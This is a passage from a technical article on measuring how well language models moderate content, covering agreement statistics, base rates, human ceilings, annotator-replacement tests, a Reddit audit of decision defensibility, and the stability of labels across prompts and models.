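4. The team publishes a new fixed version, with every label tied to a particular version of the moderation policy.

When the policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing items under the new rules. Before altering any model, staff can compare the old and new labels to see which content the change affects.

This method fills the set with rare and borderline content, so the set doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. Tian and colleagues measure the difference by sorting images into 256 groups and comparing how common each group is in the set and on the platform.

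Experts also disagree with each other. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a golden set for checking AI judges, in which a senior expert decides the disputed items. If one standard keeps causing disputes, the team revises the labelling instructions. When experts still disagree despite clear instructions, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group of experts decides by vote. The final label doesn't record how close the vote was, so a model that agrees with a large minority of experts is marked wrong.

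Other teams remove doubtful items. For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu and colleagues dropped cases whose label depended on unsupported assumptions about intent or audience, or on a rule with several incompatible readings. The remaining labels are easier to defend, but people and models probably both score higher on these cases than they would on all the content moderators see.

Agreement also depends on whether labellers see a suggested answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images under changing rules, has people choose labels themselves in one task and judge whether the reference label is reasonable in another. People accept labels they would not always have reached alone, because they can easily miss a small clause in the rules that changes the answer. A high approval rate therefore doesn't mean that people would score equally well on the benchmark themselves.

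### Five statistics for the same posts

Take 1,000 random posts, 27 of which violate the rules according to human labellers. This is the share that people found among ModerationBench's random Bluesky posts. Model A flags nothing. Model B flags 33 posts:

| | People say violating | People say not violating |
|---|---|---|
| Model B flags | 18 | 15 |
| Model B doesn't flag | 9 | 958 |

Raw agreement is the share of posts that the model and the human moderators label the same way. Model B matches the human labels on 18 + 958 = 976 of the 1,000 posts, or 97.6%. Model A finds no violations but still scores 97.3%, because people left 973 of the posts up. About 0.29% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were hateful, so Model A would score 99.7% on them.

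Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is what we would expect if each labeller flagged the same share of posts as before but picked them at random. People flag 2.7% of the posts and Model B flags 3.3%, so

p_e = 0.027 × 0.033 + 0.973 × 0.967 = 0.942

and kappa is (0.976 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.59. For Model A, p_e is 0.973, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

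Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting how many pairs of labels match on each post, and it calculates chance from the label frequencies of the whole group. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha still works when some labels are missing, and it can treat a near miss on a severity scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete mismatch.

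Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible labels, the estimate is p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of posts that the labellers flag. When violations are rare, p_e is close to zero, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

| Statistic | Model A (flags nothing) | Model B (18 right, 15 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 97.3% | 97.6% |
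| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Some researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of legal questions that people ask chatbots, for example, two reviewers checked the labels that a model had given to 200 conversations. They agreed on 96.5% of one kind of label, with a kappa of 0.93, and on 94.9% of another, with a kappa of 0.56. For the second kind, 94% of their verdicts were "correct", so they would often have agreed by chance alone.

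AC1 doesn't distinguish Model B from a model that never finds a violation, so in moderation it hides the problem that kappa reveals. AC1 and kappa scores also aren't comparable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports a kappa of 0.81 between its human labellers and an AC1 of 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on the posts Bluesky had labelled, but these scores don't show that the models agree with each other almost as well as the people do.

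Two models can have the same kappa and F1 but make different kinds of errors. Suppose Model C flags only 13 posts, 12 of them correctly. Its kappa is 0.59 and its F1 is 0.60, the same as for Model B. Model B catches two thirds of the violations but is wrong in nearly half of its flags, while Model C catches 44% and flags only one post wrongly. A platform that removes posts automatically would probably choose Model C, and one that sends flagged posts to reviewers might choose Model B. Both would need to see precision and recall separately to choose.

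None of the statistics shows which posts a model gets wrong. Model B's scores would be the same even if all 15 of its wrongful flags were on posts by victims quoting abuse.

### Why samples rich in violations give flattering scores

Model B, like the model in the earlier example, looks better when half of the posts in the test set break the rules. With the same error rates, it catches 333 of 500 violations and wrongly flags about 8 of 500 permitted posts. Its F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.79, its kappa from 0.59 to 0.65 and its precision from 55% to 98%. But raw agreement falls from 97.6% to about 83%, because the violations it misses are now a much larger share of all posts.

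The way researchers find violations can raise scores further. If they collect posts that a platform has already flagged, they mostly get violations that an existing system or reviewer could recognise. This probably helps explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.92 on posts Bluesky had labelled but 0.60 on random ones. Random samples also contain different permitted posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier could reliably identify hate speech in representative tweets, partly because real traffic contains so many posts that are offensive but not hateful.

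Researchers still need samples with many violations, because in a sample with only 27, each missed post lowers recall by almost four percentage points. They can measure recall on a large set of violations and the rate of wrongful flags on random posts, then calculate the expected precision at the platform's real base rate. This estimate depends on the quality of the set of violations, which should include the kinds that current systems miss.

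### The human ceiling

Reference labels contain mistakes. If 10% of them are wrong, a model that decides every post correctly agrees with only 90% of the labels, and a model that repeats the labellers' mistakes scores higher.

The effect on F1 is much larger when violations are rare. If 10% of the labels in the 1,000-post example were wrong, with errors equally likely on violating and permitted posts, about 97 permitted posts would be labelled "violating". A perfect model would then have an F1 of 0.33. With 1% of the labels wrong, its F1 would be 0.84. Labellers' mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because most permitted posts are obviously harmless, but a second check of every post marked "violating" is still worthwhile.

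A model's score therefore makes sense only beside a figure for how well people agree with each other, often called the human ceiling. The two comparisons have to match. Suppose three reviewers are each right about 90% of posts and make their mistakes independently:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 82% |
| A perfect model with one reviewer | 90% |
| A reviewer with the majority, her own vote included | 91% |
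| A model that is right 90% of the time with the majority | 88% |
| A perfect model with the majority | 97% |

When agreement is measured against the reviewers' majority vote, a model exactly as accurate as the reviewers scores slightly lower than they do (88% against 91%), because each reviewer's own vote counts toward the majority. Researchers can avoid this by comparing individuals with individuals. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) averages agreement over all ten pairs of its five annotators, and averages the automated labels' agreement with each annotator. When it compares an annotator with the automated labels, it leaves out posts that the annotator marked "uncertain", so its scores are less informative about the hardest cases.

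"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word because, in the table, a perfect model agrees with one reviewer more often than two reviewers agree with each other. A model that scores above the human figure may be more accurate than a typical reviewer, or it may share a mistake that most reviewers make.

The ceiling also depends on which posts are labelled. ModerationBench's labellers initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts. If all 31 disagreements were about whether a post was unsafe, the labellers' kappa on the random posts was at most about 0.6. That is close to Model B's 0.59 and well below the 0.81 for the whole benchmark.

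### A small study with the right design

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbots break rules against flattery, pretending to be human and similar behaviour. To check the judge against human labels, six members of their research group labelled 90 chatbot replies. They worked in pairs, and each pair labelled 30.

| Study | Comparison | Number of comparisons | Raw agreement | Kappa |
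|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 replies | Judge with a person | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| 90 replies | Two people | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| 180 replies | Judge with a person | 360 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| 180 replies | Two people | 180 | 86.7% | 0.73 |

In the study of 90 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. The sample is too small to show that the two are equal, since the annotators' 88.9% agreement with each other has a margin of error of six or seven points. Agreement also varied a lot between individuals. Kappa was 0.63 for one pair of annotators and 0.93 for another, and the judge's kappa ranged from 0.43 with one annotator to 0.86 with another.

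The study of 180 replies used 20 for each of nine rules. On flattery, two people agreed 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with a person only 70% of the time, a wider gap than the pooled figures show. The size of this gap is uncertain because it is based on just 20 replies, but judges from two other companies also fell well short of the humans on flattery.

The annotators belonged to the group that wrote the rules, so they may have understood the rules better than outsiders. If so, they agreed with each other more than ordinary moderators would, and the judge had to meet a higher standard.

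### Can a model replace an annotator?

No particular F1 or kappa justifies replacing a person with a model, because the score that people would reach differs from task to task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people.
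3. Test whether the model does at least as well, after giving it a small allowance because it costs less than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test leaves each annotator's own vote out of the standard they have to meet, so it doesn't unfairly compare people with a majority they belong to.

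The test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens on a platwhere thousands of posts go to whichever moderators are available. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. The model passes if the labels agree about as much with its label included as they do when all three are human.

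"About as well" means that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha reliably above 0.56. "Reliably" means that the loss of agreement stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the random samples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47%. Results depended most on the task, as every model passed on one dataset but none passed on a hate-speech dataset with the standard prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model increased agreement, which can happen if the model's labels are less erratic than a typical annotator's.

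One dataset of simple photographs had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on clear-cut tasks, but most moderation decisions have no independent correct answer.

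If people hardly agree, even a model that labels at random can pass the test, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that followed the views of the larger of two groups usually passed, however badly it represented the smaller one. The test also compares the model only with the people who took part, so a model that can replace ordinary reviewers may still be much worse than policy experts.

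### Several rules at once

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every rule right. These scores look low because small error rates on individual rules add up, as in OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard.

*EUDAIMONIA* shows the same effect in real data. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the individual checks, the lowest rate among 26 models, yet it broke at least one rule on 32.2% of the queries, which averaged about three checks each. The two figures are equally valid, but the first measures how often the model breaks a given rule, and the second measures how often a user receives a reply that breaks at least one.

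People's exact-match scores fall in the same way. If two reviewers agree 95% of the time on each of ten rules, and their disagreements are independent across rules, they would give the same ten answers for only about 60% of posts. A model's exact-match score should therefore appear beside one for people.

### How platforms measure their own accuracy

Pinterest separates reliability, which is how well labellers agree with each other, from correctness, which is how well they match the experts' labels in the golden set. If labellers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding, and Pinterest can retrain them on that point. If they don't agree with each other, the rule may be unclear or the training may have failed.

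Tian and colleagues used a golden set of adult content to compare models with one ordinary reviewer. The table gives differences from that reviewer in percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that a labeller flags.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
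| GPT-5, prompt to limit wrongful flags | −5.8 | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as one ordinary reviewer. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 was 0.9 points more accurate than the reviewer, but that result depends on the share of items that violate the rules. The figures in the table imply that this share is about 58% in the golden set. If it were only 1% and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 would be about 16 points less accurate than the reviewer. The real difference would probably be smaller, because ordinary posts are easier to judge than the borderline ones in the set. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

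Meta publishes its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel samples of the content on which the company has acted. Because labellers also make mistakes, two people sometimes review an item, and a third breaks ties. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so Meta's own labellers judged about one in eleven sampled actions on Facebook to be mistakes.

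The same mistakes make up a much smaller share of all content than of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. If a platform removes 100 of 10,000 posts and 9 of those removals are wrong, its precision is 91%, but it has wrongly removed only 0.09% of all posts. The 9% error rate among removals matters more to someone whose post was removed.

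TikTok's 97.6% figure, quoted by Social Media Today, covers only automated decisions, while Meta's also includes decisions by reviewers. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that TikTok is more accurate. Neither figure counts violations that the platform missed.

To include those, a platform has to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Pinterest has a language model label a daily sample for this purpose, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate how its mistakes affect the result:

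measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence, r is the model's recall and f is its false positive rate. Suppose θ is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, nearly double the true figure, although the model labels about 99.9% of the content correctly. Pinterest can correct the estimate if it knows r and f:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

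People label a random part of the same daily sample to estimate r and f. Test items from elsewhere could give misleading error rates, because the model may make more errors on widely viewed or risky posts than on others.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, Meta recorded a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which it attributes to real events. Once a model supplies the labels, an increase of 0.05 percentage points in its false positive rate would produce almost the same rise in measured prevalence.

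## Is a model wrong whenever it disagrees with a moderator?

Accuracy, F1 and kappa all count a disagreement with the reference label as the model's mistake. That is fair only if the label is the one right answer. Moderators make mistakes too, and some rules allow more than one decision.

### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose a model applies the exception for quoted abuse and leaves up the woman's video, but a moderator removes it.

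The model may be wrong. Perhaps the woman added an insult of her own at the end of the caption, and the model missed it.

The moderator may also have departed from the written rules. She may have forgotten the exception for quoted slurs, which is an error, or she may be enforcing an unwritten local custom. Some communities never tolerate a particular slur, even in quotation.

The rules may also permit either outcome. If the caption repeats the slur without quotation marks, one reader could decide that the woman is still reporting the man's words, and another that she is now using the slur herself.

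An F1 score counts each of these as a missed violation, but the remedies differ. A platform can retrain the model in the first case, correct the moderator or write down the custom in the second, and clarify the rule in the third.

Moderators disagree with each other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large Reddit forums. Two moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. Their decisions differed from what had happened to the comments 26% and 28% of the time, respectively.

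Moderation logs show only the disagreements that moderators act on. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. About 13.5% of these actions belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. The paper describes this as one case in seven, but each disputed case contains at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million items were disputed.

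In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One keyword filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched its list for a banned topic. When one human reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, although 51 days is a small difference, and senior moderators may also have the authority to overrule others.

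The best of six language models in the study averaged an F1 of 0.61 on comments where human moderators had not disagreed. On comments where they had, it averaged about 0.51, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The models were given the comment and the community's rules but not the surrounding conversation. Newer models may do better.

### Auditing decisions against the written rules

*Escaping the Agreement Trap*, by two Reddit employees (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), proposes asking whether a decision can be derived from the written rules, whatever the moderator decided. The paper examines more than 193,000 decisions that a model made about Reddit content, none of which affected live moderation.

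A second model, the auditor, receives the content, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules, its past decisions, and the decision under review. It doesn't choose a label itself. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, weighs the precedents, and states whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. Only then does it give one of three verdicts:

- Robustly defensible: a rule clearly authorises the decision.
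- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- Indefensible: no rule supports the decision, the content complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on something the rules don't contain.

The defensibility index is the share of decisions with either of the first two verdicts. The ambiguity index is the share for which the auditor marks the opposite decision as also supportable under the rules. The random sample represents ordinary traffic in 398 communities, and the balanced sample contains extra contested cases.

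| Measure | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Matched the moderator but indefensible | About 6% | 5.8% |

O'Herlihy and Català emphasise the gap of 33 to 47 percentage points between F1 and the defensibility index. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderator approved, while the defensibility index includes them. On the balanced sample, the model and the moderators disagreed about 6,760 decisions and agreed on the other 66%. The gap between this agreement rate and the defensibility index is 21 points, compared with 33 points when F1 is used.

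For missed removals, where moderators removed a post and the model approved it, the auditor found a basis in the rules for the model's decision about 80% of the time. The last row of the table shows that in about 6% of decisions, the model matched the moderator but the auditor found no basis in the rules for the decision, perhaps because both were following the same unwritten habit.

The auditor attributed 1,311 of the 6,760 disagreements to model error. O'Herlihy and Català attribute the other 5,449 to unwritten norms or ambiguous rules. They don't say how many belong to each, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The auditor saw support for the opposite decision in about 4,950 cases across the whole balanced sample. Many of those must be indefensible decisions, since a wrong removal usually means the rules support approval. If the auditor behaved as it did in repeat audits of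 the random sample, the rules permit both outcomes in at most about half of the 5,449, and in the rest the auditor thought the rules supported the model and not the moderator.

This also shows a weakness in the ambiguity index, which counts a case as ambiguous when the decision is plainly wrong and the opposite one is right.

### What more detailed rules change

The study's clearest experiment used r/AskReddit, a large forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor check the same 37,286 decisions three times, giving it more detail about the same rules each time.

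| Rule text | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| With short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, which other communities could write with little effort. The effect was mainly on removals, whose ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. An approval only requires that no rule was broken, but a removal needs a rule that authorises it, and a heading such as "No questions seeking professional advice" leaves a lot of doubt about what it covers.

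Because only the rule text changed, this is good evidence that detail in the rules affects the auditor's verdicts. It doesn't show that human moderators would agree more often. r/AskReddit's rules are also unusually mature. In a community whose moderators disagree about what to ban, writing the descriptions might start an argument.

### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català suggest using the two indices to decide where a model may act without a human. A community would qualify if it had at least 25 audited decisions, of which at least 90% were defensible and no more than 15% were ambiguous. Human reviewers would handle decisions in the other communities. Of the 4,565 communities in the data, 270 had enough audited decisions to assess. Those that qualified accounted for 78.6% of the decisions.

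The paper states that this rule cuts the rate of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72%, and calls that a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the drop is 52%. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying the rate of indefensible decisions by the share of decisions automated. With everything automated, there would be about 6.1 indefensible decisions per 100. With 77.4% automated and 2.76% of those indefensible, there would be about 2.1, which is 65% fewer. But part of that reduction comes from automating less. Automating a random 77.4% of decisions would reduce risk by about 23% on the same calculation. The calculation also leaves out any indefensible decisions that the human reviewers make.

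Even the 52% may be too high, because the same decisions are used to select the communities and to measure the result. A community with the minimum of 25 decisions can have up to three ambiguous ones and still qualify. If its true ambiguity rate were 20%, it would meet that limit by luck about 23% of the time. A fairer test would select communities using one month's decisions and measure the result on the next month's.

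The rule also applies to whole communities rather than to individual posts. In a community with mostly clear rules, the model would still decide on the video with the quoted slur by itself, however ambiguous the case was. A platform could instead send a post to a person whenever the auditor finds support for both decisions.

### Is the auditor too lenient?

An auditor that accepted almost any decision would produce the same gap between agreement and defensibility, however poor the moderation model was. Approvals are especially easy to accept, because the auditor can reject one only by finding a violation that the moderation model missed. According to an appendix, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderation model and the auditor on the balanced sample, so it could easily have missed the same violation twice.

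For comparison, *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well models could check feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose that Reddit's auditor accepted 96% of defensible decisions and 75% of indefensible ones. It would then approve 80% of the missed removals even if only 24% of them were really defensible:

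0.24 × 96% + 0.76 × 75% = 80%

Checking feedback on programs is a different task, and Reddit's auditor may be much stricter. Still, the auditor distinguishes between decisions to some extent. On the balanced sample, it labeled as indefensible 19% of the decisions that moderators disagreed with, compared with about 9% of those they agreed with.

O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to the charge that their method is circular, and one of them is backwards. They argue that an auditor biased towards the moderation model would have found few of its decisions defensible, but such an auditor would find many of them defensible, as theirs did.

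A better reply is their survey, in which 121 people rated how defensible 30 cases were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with a score derived from the auditor's word probabilities. With 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A correlation also compares only the order of the cases, so an auditor could rank them much as people do and still accept too many.

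They also point to r/AskReddit, where the auditor's answers changed with the rule text. This shows that the auditor responds to the rules, but not that it is strict enough, since it rated over 97% of decisions defensible even when it had only the headings.

The last reply is that the auditor's scores tend to vary more across repeated audits in cases it calls ambiguous. But the scores and the ambiguity labels come from the same model, so both can reflect the same mistakes. The repeated audits also showed that some verdicts are uncertain. In 44 of 100 contested cases, the auditor called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of 1,000 runs.

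A separate test with deliberately corrupted cases is stronger evidence that the auditor is not extremely lenient. The auditor's scores, together with a check that the cited rule exists, caught 115 of 123 reversed decisions and 54 of 77 decisions with invented justifications. But in the paper's analysis, all the invented justifications that went undetected defended approvals of content that should have come down. The missed removals behind the 80% figure are the same type of decision.

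The researchers' employer also has an interest in the result, which would make automated moderation look safer than agreement scores suggest. A fairly small study could address most of these doubts. Experts from outside Reddit could read a few hundred disagreements, without knowing which decision came from the model, and say which decisions the rules support.

Whether a decision follows from the rules is partly a matter of judgement, so even experts might not settle every case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two co-authors reviewed posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had labelled differently, and judged which label Bluesky's policy better supported. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25. For example, Gemma labelled a post that combined a crude sexual insult with a reference to Christ as intolerant, and Qwen labelled it as rude. One co-author accepted both labels,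 while the other preferred Gemma's.

### Is a moderator's context part of the rule?

The Reddit audit treats the written text as the standard and a moderator's unwritten knowledge as a departure from it. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, give a reason to treat the unwritten knowledge as the standard instead. They draw on the political theory of street-level bureaucrats, such as police officers and teachers, whose everyday decisions become the rules people actually live under. If the police never fine drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the effective limit is higher than the posted one.

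Their example from moderation is Facebook's ban on nudity. After protests in 2008, the company allowed pictures of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted if the baby wasn't feeding, or if the child was older. The written exception didn't cover these cases, so the moderators' decisions became part of the rule.

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that people can rethink a rule before deciding an unusual case, while an algorithm can adjust only after someone corrects it. Their argument applies less well to a language model that reasons about the rule for each post. But the model's reasoning about one post doesn't change how it reads the rule for the next, unless someone edits the rule's text or adds the decision to the model's precedents.

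Moderators also have information that the auditor isn't given. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the queue where they review reported posts. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. A moderator might remove an ambiguous joke because the user has spent weeks provoking people. The auditor's listed inputs don't include that history, so it could label the model's approval defensible even when the moderator had good grounds for removal.

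This objection is strong when the missing context is a fact, such as the conversation or the user's history, because a platform can give that to the model. It is weaker when the context is a custom that users can't read, and even moderators don't share all of these customs. One moderator in the survey checks how a user behaves in other communities, while another refuses to punish anyone for what they do elsewhere.

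Experimental evidence also suggests that people don't apply a rule only by checking whether an item has the features it bans. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether an item had certain features and others whether it broke a rule banning those features. The second group found fewer violations than the first group's answers implied. For online comments, the average difference was under 8 percentage points, and only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different labels. The difference was much larger for school meals and pets. This effect can't explain Reddit's missed removals, because there the moderators were the stricter side.

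### Should a model preserve disagreement?

Other researchers object to reducing several people's views to one label. If 12 of 20 people call a post hateful, a majority vote records "hateful" and discards the other eight labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes alternatives, such as training a model on the whole distribution of labels (here 60% and 40%) or having it predict each person's label separately.

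*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns how each annotator tends to label comments, which lets a moderator choose explicitly whose views count. The moderator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the ordinary training data implied, and they changed 14% of the decisions.

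For the quoted slur, a platform could give most of the jury seats to people the slur targets. That choice is defensible, but the platform still has to make it. The jury also predicts what its members find toxic, which may differ from what the platform's rules prohibit.

A simpler change is to let people give more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that someone who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable has to pick one if the form allows only one answer. People and models may choose differently in such cases, which looks like a disagreement about the content. In a test with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual agreement check performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Like the Reddit audit, this method allows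 more than one decision to be right, but here people decide which ones are reasonable.

Koshy and colleagues use predicted disagreement to decide which posts need several moderators. In a simulation on a large set of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView and a smaller dataset, 60% of cases had to go to a panel, which would be a lot of extra work for volunteers.

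### The case for one fixed reading

A platform eventually has to leave a post up or act against it, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts the same way. This is the argument for rules that leave front-line reviewers no discretion. Chakrabarti and colleagues built such rules into CoPE's training.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much written guidance helps people agree on labels. They split 60 people into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets. In the group that gave personal opinions of whether a tweet was hateful, agreement measured by kappa was 0.20. The group given only a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15. With detailed guidelines, kappa rose to 0.78, and pairs of people agreed on about 94% of the tweets. A definition alone therefore does little to make people consistent, which fits the finding from r/AskReddit that headings leave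 many decisions open.

A fixed reading has drawbacks. Someone has to choose it, and the people it affects may have no say. O'Herlihy and Català also say that Reddit keeps some rules broad on purpose, because specific rules can create loopholes and need rewriting whenever something new appears.

Platforms can use disagreement while they write a rule and still enforce one reading afterwards. For quoted slurs, a platform could ask the people the slurs target whether victims should be able to repeat them, and look at the cases where they disagree. It could then write the answer into the rule, with examples. If the rule allowed the woman's video, a model that left it up would be right even if a moderator removed it.

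## How stable are the labels a model gives?

A platform that has settled its rule on quoted slurs needs a model that applies the rule the same way every time. Reliability is how consistently the model gives the same label, and validity is whether the label is right under the rules. Suppose the platform runs the woman's video, which the rules allow, through its moderation model ten times. A model that labels it "violating" all ten times is perfectly reliable but always wrong. If the model instead labels it "not violating" six times out of ten, the platform gets the right label only when it happens to use one of those six runs.

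Researchers test reliability by keeping the content fixed and changing something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the wording of the prompt. They can also change the criterion the model applies, in which case a good model should sometimes change its label.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so two runs on the same post can produce different labels. In Meta's experiment with six answers per example, fewer than a tenth of the examples received mixed labels. Labels for hard cases are much less stable, as the repeated audits of contested Reddit decisions showed.

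Engineers can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model then nearly always gives its most probable answer. This makes the label repeatable but no more accurate, and it hides how close the case was. The label's probability seldom shows how close it was either, because that probability is usually near 0 or 1 once the model has written a rationale.

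A majority vote over several runs helps only if each run is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority of nine runs is right 73% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of giving the right label, but only 27% of the time if each run has a 40% chance.

### Rewording the prompt

The largest study of prompts and labels comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several versions of each prompt, producing 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

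The largest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. Tasks on which people agreed well did not have a lower risk than others.

A researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real effect, the researcher could reverse its direction. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style is reliably safer, but switching between prompts can still change a particular result. A platform that rewords its moderation prompt should therefore relabel some old posts with the new wording before comparing this month's violation rate with last month's.

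### Changing the model or its version

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) had seven systems score the same 1.3 million artificial sentences for hate speech, from 0 to 1. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and sometimes a call to act against the group. Others were neutral or positive. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores for four kinds of sentence.

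| Sentences | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, about "woke people" | 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) | 0.943 (Mistral's moderation service) |
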